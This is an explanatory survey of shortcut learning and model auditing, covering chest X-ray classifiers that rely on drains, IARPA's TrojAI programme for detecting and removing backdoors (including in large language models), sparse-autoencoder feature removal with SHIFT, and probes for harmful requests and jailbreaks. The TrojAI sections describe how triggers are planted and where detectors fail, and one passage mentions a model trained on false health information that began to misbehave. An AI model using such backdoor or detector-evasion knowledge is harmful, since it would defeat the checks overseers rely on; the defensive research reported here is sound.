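Adding metadata to the images helped in all three tests, but adding the reports as well, with every source weighted equally, made the results worse. The score of 0.909 is less impressive than it looks because the metadata record whether an image is a side view. With wrong labels, slice discovery from images was no better than looking at all the errors together. The scores may also overstate how well the framework works, because the researchers counted only the best of up to five slices in each run, and an auditor looking for an unknown defect could not tell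 which slice was best.

The words were more consistent than the groups. "Tube" and "line" came up for the devices, "lateral" for the side views, and "portable" consistently for the frontal images. "Portable" is correct because portable X-rays are taken from the front, but a reader has to know this to recognize it. The method also depends on what radiologists write in their reports, which mention tubes but are unlikely to mention the sharpness of the image.

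### Drains and foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a network trained on large, varied data and then used for many tasks. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models trained on X-rays and text. They classified each image by comparing its embedding with those of two phrases, one naming the disease and the other "no findings". Five models detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had been no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose.

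Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of MedCLIP, one of the six. They found a much smaller gap, with an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. But they appear to have split the disease-free images by drain as well. If so, either all the images in a group have a drain or none do, and the drain cannot help to tell the sick from the healthy. A classifier that detected only drains would score about 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, so the small gap is not evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains.

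Poor labels make such audits harder. For patients without pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues had to use drain labels produced by another network. According to these labels, 46% of the test images without pneumothorax showed a drain, which seems too many, yet three of the five images that the researchers inspected had a drain that the labels missed. CheXpert, another standard dataset, has no drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore used a drain detector, whose AUROC was 0.84 on 60 images, and discarded every image for which the detector's output was uncertain.

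### Deciding which cues are spurious

A network can easily detect both chest drains and metal implants. In the X-rays of arms and legs, the label "abnormal" covers implants, so detecting the metal is part of the task. Detecting a drain does not help find untreated pneumothorax, however, because drains are inserted after the diagnosis. Clinicians know this and know which patients the tool is for, but the images and labels do not contain that information.

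Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so a network may be correct to predict pneumonia more often in portable images. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier that uses this cue might stay accurate at other hospitals but still have little clinical value. The doctor already knows that the patient is very ill and wants to know what is in the lungs.

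DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that clinicians should help to design studies and identify possible confounders, and that each hospital should contribute patients both with and without the disease. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) let clinicians direct development by describing the classifier they wanted to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on drains. The agent proposed training a drain detector to supply the missing drain labels. It then balanced the training data across patients with and without drains, and penalised the classifier for representing drains internally.

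Images with drains made up 40% of the false alarms from a classifier developed without this request, but 19% of those from the new classifier. The share would be expected to be 16% if drains played no role. AUROC on images without drains rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.701 to 0.898 on X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya. The new classifier also depended less on drains than two medical foundation models, including CLEAR, which is known for resisting shortcuts. However, Zech and colleagues had already described the drain shortcut in 2018, so the agent might have thought of it without the clinician.

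The classifier still needs careful checking. At its default setting, it detects only 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain. The agent's instructions for users justify this setting, which favours avoiding false alarms, on the grounds that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer pneumothoraces.

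## Hidden and accidental triggers in IARPA's TrojAI programme

The X-ray classifiers learned their shortcuts by accident, but someone who controls a classifier's training can also give it a shortcut on purpose. A classifier with this kind of hidden defect, called a trojan or backdoor, works normally until a certain trigger appears in the input, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* describes a traffic-sign classifier that has learned to read stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed limit signs. Test accuracy does not reveal such a defect, because the test images do not contain the trigger. The trigger can also be an ordinary object that exists naturally in the world but is present only when the attacker wants to manipulate the classifier (IARPA, 2024).

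The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 to develop ways of detecting trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the situation the programme was meant to address, in which an organisation receives a finished model from someone else, often cannot see the training data, and has to decide whether to use it. The threat is still mostly hypothetical. When researchers ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

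In most rounds, the programme asked only for a single probability that the model contains a trojan. A full diagnosis would also identify the trigger, which determines when the model fails, and show that someone had planted it, which explains why.

### Testing detectors on sealed models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with several partners. Over the programme they built 19,264 models, about half with trojans. The models classified images, detected objects, analysed text, played simple games or recognised malware, and the later ones included large language models.

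For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training models for teams to develop detectors on. To keep researchers from inspecting the test models by hand, NIST kept those models on its own servers and ran the submitted detectors on machines without a network connection. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST used the third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions. Later rounds had fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned.

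The testers required the clean models to be highly accurate, because a badly trained classifier may consistently mistake one class for another, which looks much like a trojan. Even a well-trained classifier can make errors on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to fool it, so the testers also tried to make the models robust to these. False alarms still remained a major problem.

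The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one, where *p* is the detector's probability of a trojan. A confident mistake greatly worsens this score. In the August 2020 round, one detector had an AUROC of 0.71 but an average cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 0.5 for every model. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. This is less useful to a buyer than in a competition, because a buyer may have only one model and nothing to rank it against. NIST also warns that the leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

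### Looking for signs in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found a sign of trojans in the last layer, which computes the logit z of each class c from a list of features h:

$$z_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\, h_i + b_c$$

In most common networks, these features cannot be negative. A trigger that works on every image makes the network put very different images in one class, so a much wider range of features must lead to that class than to the others. The weights w for that class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. Dixon's Q-test is a simple check for this. It divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. If the sums for five classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.0, then Q = 2.6 / 3.0 = 0.87. If the last sum is 2.6 instead, Q is only 0.33.

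This test at least indicates which class the attacker chose, which most of the programme's weight analysis did not. Teams computed statistics for each training model, such as the mean, extremes and singular values of its weights, and trained an ordinary classifier to separate clean models from trojaned ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method that uses the individual weights as inputs to a logistic regression.

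Individual weights are hard to compare across networks because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, so the 500th weight of one may not correspond to the 500th weight of the other. Sorting the weights in each layer by value helps, and it raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign models trained from random starting weights. But when the models all started from the same pretrained network, their weights were already aligned, and sorting discarded useful information. In one such test, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

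A TrojAI detector outputs the probability that a model contains a trojan. A buyer who gets a score of 0.97 has good reason to reject the model, but does not know which inputs it would fail on or what caused the suspicious pattern.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that sends many different inputs to the same class. For image classifiers, a common form of the objective is

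$$\min_{m,\,\delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here x is a clean image, δ a pattern, and m a mask that determines where the pattern replaces the image. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier f predicts t. The last term penalises large masks, with weight λ. The defender repeats the search for every class t. If the search finds patches of about 400 pixels for nine classes and a patch of only 30 pixels for the tenth, the tenth is suspicious.

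Unlike weight analysis, inversion produces a hypothesis about what makes the model fail, which someone can check by adding the patch to new images. It is also slow. For object detectors, some earlier scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, while the programme allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University developed ODSCAN, which reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly narrowing the search to the most promising classes and regions.

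Text poses a different problem because a word cannot change by a small amount. The Purdue team's PICCOLO treats the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9, but even when it correctly flags a model, it may give the buyer only part of the trigger.

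### Which method worked when

The next table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in four rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

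Weight analysis worked well when the training models closely resembled the test models. The first object detection round used two network designs and one dataset. The second used more designs and several datasets, and the logistic regression on individual weights scored only 0.52, about the same as guessing. Inversion worked better because it examines each model's behaviour directly.

Weight analysis also tends to become less effective as models grow. In a large network, a trojan can be spread across many tiny weight changes, none of which stands out. Another reason may be that larger models yield more statistics, so a detector must be trained on more models to avoid fitting noise.

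The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because there were only 12 test models and each planted response was a fixed sequence of words. The winning method, BAIT, searched for that response instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues it with unusual certainty. If BAIT succeeds, the buyer learns the planted response but not what triggers it. Searching for the trigger is much harder because a vocabulary of 32,000 fragments allows about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five.

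The testers then ran the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores fell, in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. A similar test on older question-answering models had lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters.

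### Triggers that nobody planted

Some clean models behave as if they had a trojan, even though nobody tampered with their training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases seldom do, so the classifier may label any site with a pitch a school. An army could then hide a base by building a pitch, which would work like a trigger.

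Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory investigated such "natural trojans". They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. They define a natural vulnerability as a feature that can be altered to change the prediction without changing the true class. They suspected that these vulnerabilities caused many of the false alarms.

They first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In the first 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean models (7%), and the share ranged from 1% to 14% by round. These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, the method behind Barlow's robust features. In one round, half of them came from just one of the 11 datasets in use, a set of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round.

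The 7% is a rate of shared false alarms, and the researchers did not confirm that any of these models had a natural vulnerability. Other evidence suggests that shared false alarms and natural vulnerabilities are different things. The Purdue team found that natural triggers were common in the second round, when the models had no adversarial training, yet only 2 of that round's 72 clean models were on the list, possibly because the best detectors already ignored such triggers. The team's filter, Ex-Ray, checks whether a suspected trigger merely changes the features that normally distinguish two classes. For example, if two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses should change the classifier's answer, so that change is not a sign of a trojan.

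In the next experiment, the researchers searched directly for natural triggers by optimising patches to make clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers misread signs. The patches were small, medium or large, and lay either on the sign or in a corner of the picture. Large patches fooled both kinds of model, probably because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign.

Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, were more informative. In trojaned models, some succeeded more than 80% of the time, and many of these reproduced the planted trigger. After the researchers set those aside, clean and trojaned models gave similar results, and no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%. Planted triggers worked almost every time. Patches of random noise or a picture of an unfamiliar sign did much worse than the optimised ones, so covering part of the sign was usually not enough.

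The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers and did not distort the programme's scores. However, the experiment provided little evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 108 clean models in that round was on the list of shared false alarms.

Their last study looked for shortcuts without optimising anything. They trained a classifier on satellite images of about 60 kinds of place and compared its error rates under different conditions, such as the hour, the month, the cloud cover and the map zone. For images of one class, with error rate p among n images that meet a condition and p′ among the n′ others, they computed

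$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where p* is the error rate for all of these images together. If the classifier gets 40 of 400 images wrong inside a certain time window and 480 of 1,600 outside it, then z is −8.2. Values beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual for a single comparison if the condition made no difference.

For military facilities, z was −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 and −15.5 for map zones 36 to 40. This is essentially slice discovery with metadata. The researchers kept the most extreme of many time windows and did not repeat the measurement on new images, but values this far from zero are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

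The cause is less certain, because the method assumes that the conditions are independent. Zones 36 to 40 cover much of the Middle East. If the times are in universal time, 8:00 to 9:00 is late morning or around noon there, and many imaging satellites pass overhead in the late morning. The two findings could therefore reflect the same images, and the hour itself might not affect the classifier.

### Trying to see a trojan from inside

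Reese and colleagues also report attempts to explain known trojans. One attempt applied sparse autoencoders to two question-answering models, a clean model and a model trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". If a feature represented the trojan, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. The two models differed, but they differed in the same way on harmless text, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found such a feature.

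A simpler method worked better. For each layer of a language model, the researchers averaged the internal activity on inputs that set off the trojan and on inputs that did not, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new inputs. In tests on 40 models, the best layer had a median AUROC of 0.993, and performance mostly levelled off after the fourth layer. Such a probe could warn a user when a trojan becomes active. To build it, however, the researchers needed examples containing the trigger, which a buyer with a suspicious model does not have.

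The third attempt, FEUD, was meant to make recovered triggers easier to recognise. It finds a rough trigger image by inversion, uses one network to describe it in words, and uses an image generator to redraw it from that description. In a competition, 100 people tried to pick the trigger shown in each picture from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a sandwich 88% of the time, but an apple only 3% of the time and the texture of elephant skin 5%. Guessing would have given 12.5%, so the apple and elephant-skin pictures led people to the wrong answer. The average for the 12 triggers with published results was 45%. A real investigator would not have a list of options that includes the right answer.

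### Removing a trojan

An organisation may want to repair a trojaned model instead of discarding it. In its last year, the programme ran separate rounds for this and scored the repairs by fidelity. If s is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works and a is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}}$$

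A repair that lowers the trojan's success rate from 100% to 4% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 88% has a fidelity of 0.94. A team from SRI International reached this score on image classifiers with a network that corrects the classifier's internal activity as the classifier runs but leaves the trojan in its weights. For language models, where a test of general knowledge replaces accuracy, the best leaderboard score in late December 2024 was 0.52.

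Knowing the trigger can make a repair more effective. In one experiment on text models, the Purdue team used triggers recovered by inversion to remove trojans, and the trojans' success rate on triggered inputs fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. NIST could measure fidelity because it had planted the triggers and kept examples of them. A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot check whether a repair has worked, and if the model was already clean, the repair may have lowered its accuracy without any benefit.

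## Finding the cause inside a profession classifier that used gender

An unintended shortcut in a classifier is hard to detect and remove when it gives the right answer on all the available data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this case called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). A person inspects the internal features that the classifier relies on and switches off those they judge irrelevant to the task.

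### Male professors and female nurses

The researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged the activations in its second-to-last layer over all the words, and trained a logistic regression on these averages to tell professors from nurses. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

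The classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of the balanced set. If "nurse" counts as a guess of "female", its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. From these two figures we can calculate its accuracy A on the combinations it had seen in training and its accuracy B on male nurses and female professors. A wrong answer about a male nurse or a female professor agrees with the person's gender, so

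$$\frac{A + B}{2} = 0.619, \qquad \frac{A + (1 - B)}{2} = 0.874$$

This gives A = 99.3% and B = 24.5%, so the classifier was almost perfect on familiar combinations but wrong on about three quarters of the others.

### Splitting internal activity into features

To find the cause, the researchers needed parts of the network that a person can understand. Single neurons are rarely suitable, because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, whose features are directions in the network's internal activity. An autoencoder writes a list of numbers x, produced by one component of the language model, as

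$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here v is the direction of a feature, f is its activation (how strongly it is present), b is a constant, and ε is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert \hat x - x \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where x̂ is everything on the right of the first equation except ε. The first term penalises poor reproduction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should represent.

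Marks and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each component of Pythia-70M on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as x has numbers. The remainder still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activity, and someone using SHIFT cannot interpret or remove anything represented only there.

### Estimating the effect of each feature

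The most direct way to measure a feature's effect is to set its activation to zero, run the classifier again and record how much the loss m changes. The autoencoders had hundreds of thousands of features between them, so the researchers estimated the change:

$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(0 - f_i)$$

The gradient is how fast the loss changes when the activation changes slightly, and the second factor is the size of the change. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for many features at once. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.2, removing it should raise the loss by 0.6, so the classifier was using it to reach the right label.

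This first-order approximation assumes that the gradient stays constant as the feature's activation falls to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) warn in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the approximation is poor when the output has levelled off. Suppose a feature adds 6 to the logit for "nurse", and the classifier would give "nurse" a probability of 0.5 without it. Removing the feature raises the loss by 0.69. But the probability is close to 1 while the feature is active, so the gradient is nearly zero and the estimated increase is only 0.015.

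Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was usually accurate but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation. In the example above, this gives 0.85, which is much closer to 0.69.

### What the researchers removed

The researchers averaged each feature's effect over many biographies and found 67 features with a large effect on the classifier. For each one, they read the passages of general text that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely in the language model's predictions when the feature was off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. One of the features they kept responded to "nurse" and "RN".

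They then set the 55 features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the logistic regression on the same male professors and female nurses. The table gives the results on the balanced set, where a prediction unrelated to gender would match gender 50% of the time.

| | Profession right | Matches gender | Profession right, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
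| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Calculated as before, SHIFT raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors from 24.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on the familiar combinations fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining brought the overall result level with that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining could easily have restored the classifier's reliance on gender, because the training data still rewarded it. It did not, which suggests that the removal left little usable information about gender.

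The concept bottleneck was the strongest competitor that did not use balanced data. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so it requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance. The two rows "chosen with balanced data" had an unfair advantage, since software used the balanced labels to pick the neurons or features most responsible for predicting gender. With neurons, this still did much worse than SHIFT. With features, it matched SHIFT's overall accuracy, so the researchers' judgements were about as good as a selection based on the answers. (Its worst-group figure does not fit the other two in its row if the four groups were equally large.)

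The researchers had also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could not interpret the neurons. In a separate survey, machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated how interpretable the influential features and neurons for this task were, from 0 to 100. The features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. People without that background might find the features harder to understand.

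Removing 43 of 46 features reduced accuracy more on a larger language model, Gemma 2 2B. The classifier's answers no longer followed gender, but it identified the profession correctly only 76.0% of the time. Retraining raised this to 95.0%.

### What this adds to a heat map or a slice

Slice discovery would not have found this shortcut in the training data, because the classifier made almost no errors on male professors and female nurses. A heat map of one biography might have highlighted "she", but would not have given the engineer a way to stop the classifier from using the word. All biographies share the same features, so an engineer can switch one off everywhere and measure the effect.

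In SHIFT, the information that separates gender from profession comes from the person who judges the features, helped by unlabelled general text in which women have all kinds of jobs. The experiment shows that a person can remove a known cue without labelled counterexamples. It is weaker evidence that a person would notice an unknown cue, because the researchers knew they were looking for gender.

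Some newer methods try to avoid the human judgement. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that a logistic regression relies more on cues along which the internal activity varies a lot, and that shortcuts are often such cues. Whitening rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction, and can be done without knowing the shortcut.

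In their synthetic example, the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. For their settings, with both cues on the same scale, their formula gives the real cue a weight of about 0.97 and the shortcut about 0.02. As the agreement approaches 100%, both weights approach 0.50. Whitening alone would therefore not favor profession over gender on training data like those of Marks and colleagues.

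*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another method, which looks for the shortcut in how extra training changed a model's weights. The method's guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and the paper suggests that someone who knows the field inspect the candidate shortcuts and decide which to remove.

### Deleting the gendered words

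The most direct criticism of the experiment is that the task was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler repair, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and train the classifier on what is left. Trained on activity from an early layer of Pythia-70M, this classifier was 93.7% accurate on balanced data and 89.2% accurate in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Trained on activity from the layer that Marks and colleagues used, it was 86.5% accurate.

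The post also repeats SHIFT with only some of the 55 features. Removing only the ten features that represent individual words before the language model processes them further gave 85.6% accuracy. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%. Most of what SHIFT achieved could thus have come from deleting words in a roundabout way. The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

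In a later online discussion, Samuel Marks agreed that the task was easier than expected and was less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. Marks argued that the main achievement was removing a known shortcut without labelled data that isolates it, which few other techniques can do, rather than discovering the shortcut. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since a team could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

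For biographies, that doubt seems justified, because it is easy to find a few male nurses. It is less convincing for cues that nobody can delete or rearrange. A hospital cannot remove sharpness from an X-ray the way one can delete "she" from a sentence. But no test has yet shown that removing features with SHIFT works where deleting words fails.

SHIFT has since become the basis of a standard test for sparse autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a score of 1 means that removing the selected features recovers all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means that it recovers none. On this scale, the original experiment would score

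$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = 0.86$$

before retraining. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the test to compare ways of training autoencoders. In the standard version, software selects the features by their estimated effect. The score can therefore show that an autoencoder keeps gender apart from profession, but it cannot show that a person reading the features would recognise the problem.

### A feature for cryptographic keys

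Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that were more active when a model made errors. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". It got 239 right (79.7%) and 61 wrong. For each of 24,576 features in one layer, they compared the average activation on the failures with the average on the successes.

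The feature with the largest standardised difference had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. A public catalogue labels it as a feature for cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the sentence's object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255. One possible explanation is that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and fails to identify who is giving what to whom.

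The researchers then tested this explanation in three ways:

- They removed the feature from the 45 sentences about keys. If it caused the errors, accuracy should have risen towards the model's usual level. It went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is a change from three correct answers to two.
- They predicted failures from the layer's raw activity, without an autoencoder. The AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the 100 features that differed most between failures and successes.
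- They repeated the analysis with five random samples of sentences, including the original one. The model failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the sentences about keys every time, but the "cryptographic keys" feature came first in only one sample.

The first result weakens the explanation most. The second shows that the autoencoder added no predictive power, but the researchers never needed it for prediction. It let them read the label and look for the word "keys", although a table of errors by object would have revealed the same thing. The third is less serious than it sounds, because the top three features had almost identical scores in the original sample (2.93, 2.90 and 2.89), and a slightly different set of sentences could easily change their order.

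The phrase "the keys" itself seems to cause the errors, because the generator picked the object at random, which makes the comparison between objects work like an experiment. The researchers could not establish how the phrase leads to the wrong name. They suggest that the phrase may already have caused the error by the layer they examined, that its effect may be spread over several features, or that an earlier layer may be the right place to intervene. They did not test these possibilities.

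### Single features and groups of features

Marks and colleagues removed 55 features throughout the network, while the audit of GPT-2 removed one feature in one layer. Experiments in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on a classifier that recognises aircraft in photographs suggest that this difference matters. Suppressing a feature where it was most active lowered the correct class's score by only 0.007 on average, and suppressing it across the whole image lowered the score by 0.098. Covering the corresponding part of the photograph had a much larger effect. The features marked relevant areas, but the classifier's evidence was spread over many features.

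Removing a group of features can have a clear effect on accuracy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), researchers selected sets of features that seemed to help a language model learn a task from examples in its input. Removing a whole set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design. The researchers compared this drop with 20 removals of equally large sets of similarly active features, so it was not just general damage from removing features.

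The method of choosing features also matters. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, studied a language model that had learned to give false health information and had begun to misbehave in other ways. They made two lists of 100 features. One contained the features whose activation differed most between this model and a well-behaved one, which resembles the audit's criterion. The other ranked features by the gradient times the change in activation, which estimates each feature's effect. They strengthened or weakened each feature and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. The second list contained more features that changed it, and the average change was larger. Moghadasi and Ghaderi might therefore have found a more influential feature if they had ranked features by estimated effect.

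### Detecting harmful requests in new conditions

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful for an ordinary classification task. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the internal activity of the language model Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the classifiers on requests from other datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only for synonyms of the words in a harmful request.

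In new conditions, a linear probe, a simple linear classifier on the raw activity, had an AUROC of about 0.999, and classifiers that used only a few features did worse. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a classifier with fewer features has less opportunity to pick up minor shortcuts. Classifiers that used a single feature could not even fit the training data well. Those with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse than the probe in new conditions.

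The features were missing some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reproduction of the activity, it scored 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar data and 0.048 lower in new conditions. Training the autoencoder further on conversations narrowed the second gap only to 0.039. Missing information also limits SHIFT, because a person can switch off only what the features represent.

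The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for telling harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws with simple methods that do not use an autoencoder.

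After this and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considers them useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and companies such as Goodfire build on similar features. Marks objected that the comparison provides little evidence about explanation. In SHIFT, a person decides which features to discard based on their meaning, whereas here a statistical procedure picked the features. Marks would not expect even a perfect autoencoder to beat a linear probe when features are picked statistically. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still means the autoencoder failed to find the right concept.

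The linear probe is the better detector, but it is a single direction with no description, so an engineer needs another method to find out what it responds to.

### When a feature explains a failure

A feature explains a failure if changing the feature changes the failure. To show this, an engineer has to switch the feature off on inputs the classifier gets wrong and check whether it then gets them right. Switching off equally active random features should not have the same effect, and the classifier should remain accurate on other inputs. The group of 55 gender features passes this test, although nobody has shown that any one of them is decisive.

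The "cryptographic keys" feature fails the test. It predicts errors because the same phrase activates the feature and leads to the model's errors. The evidence so far shows only that the feature accompanies the errors. It may still be relevant even if removing it does not fix them, since other features may carry the same information. An engineer could check this by removing all the features that respond to the phrase at once.

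Even when removing a feature works, its label may be wrong. A feature labelled "nursing" might respond to hospitals, or to a phrase common in nurses' biographies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) recommends treating such labels as hypotheses and testing them by rephrasing the texts that activate the feature most, without changing their meaning. If the feature stops activating, it was responding to the wording.

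An autoencoder can also reproduce the network's activity well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an autoencoder may also learn the correct direction for a property but never activate it when the property is present, so removing it would change nothing.

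The result may also depend on which autoencoder the engineer trained. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders on the same image networks from different random starting points and paired the features with the most similar directions. Removing either member of a pair had nearly the same effect on the network's output for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. For randomly shuffled pairs, the share was 0%, so the agreement was not due to chance. An engineer should therefore train a second autoencoder and repeat the removal before treating a single feature as the cause of a failure.

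## Interpretability as a product at Leap Labs and Goodfire

Unlike the researchers who removed gender from the profession classifier, a company whose model fails for an unknown reason does not know what to look for. It may also employ nobody who can examine a network's internal activity. Leap Labs and Goodfire set out to tell such companies what their models had learned.

### Drawing what a classifier expects

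Leap Labs began with image classifiers. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, describe how the company generates a prototype, a picture that a classifier finds typical of a class. The method needs the classifier but no images, so it could reveal a cue that is missing from the test data. It works in three steps:

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until the classifier gives every class about the same probability.
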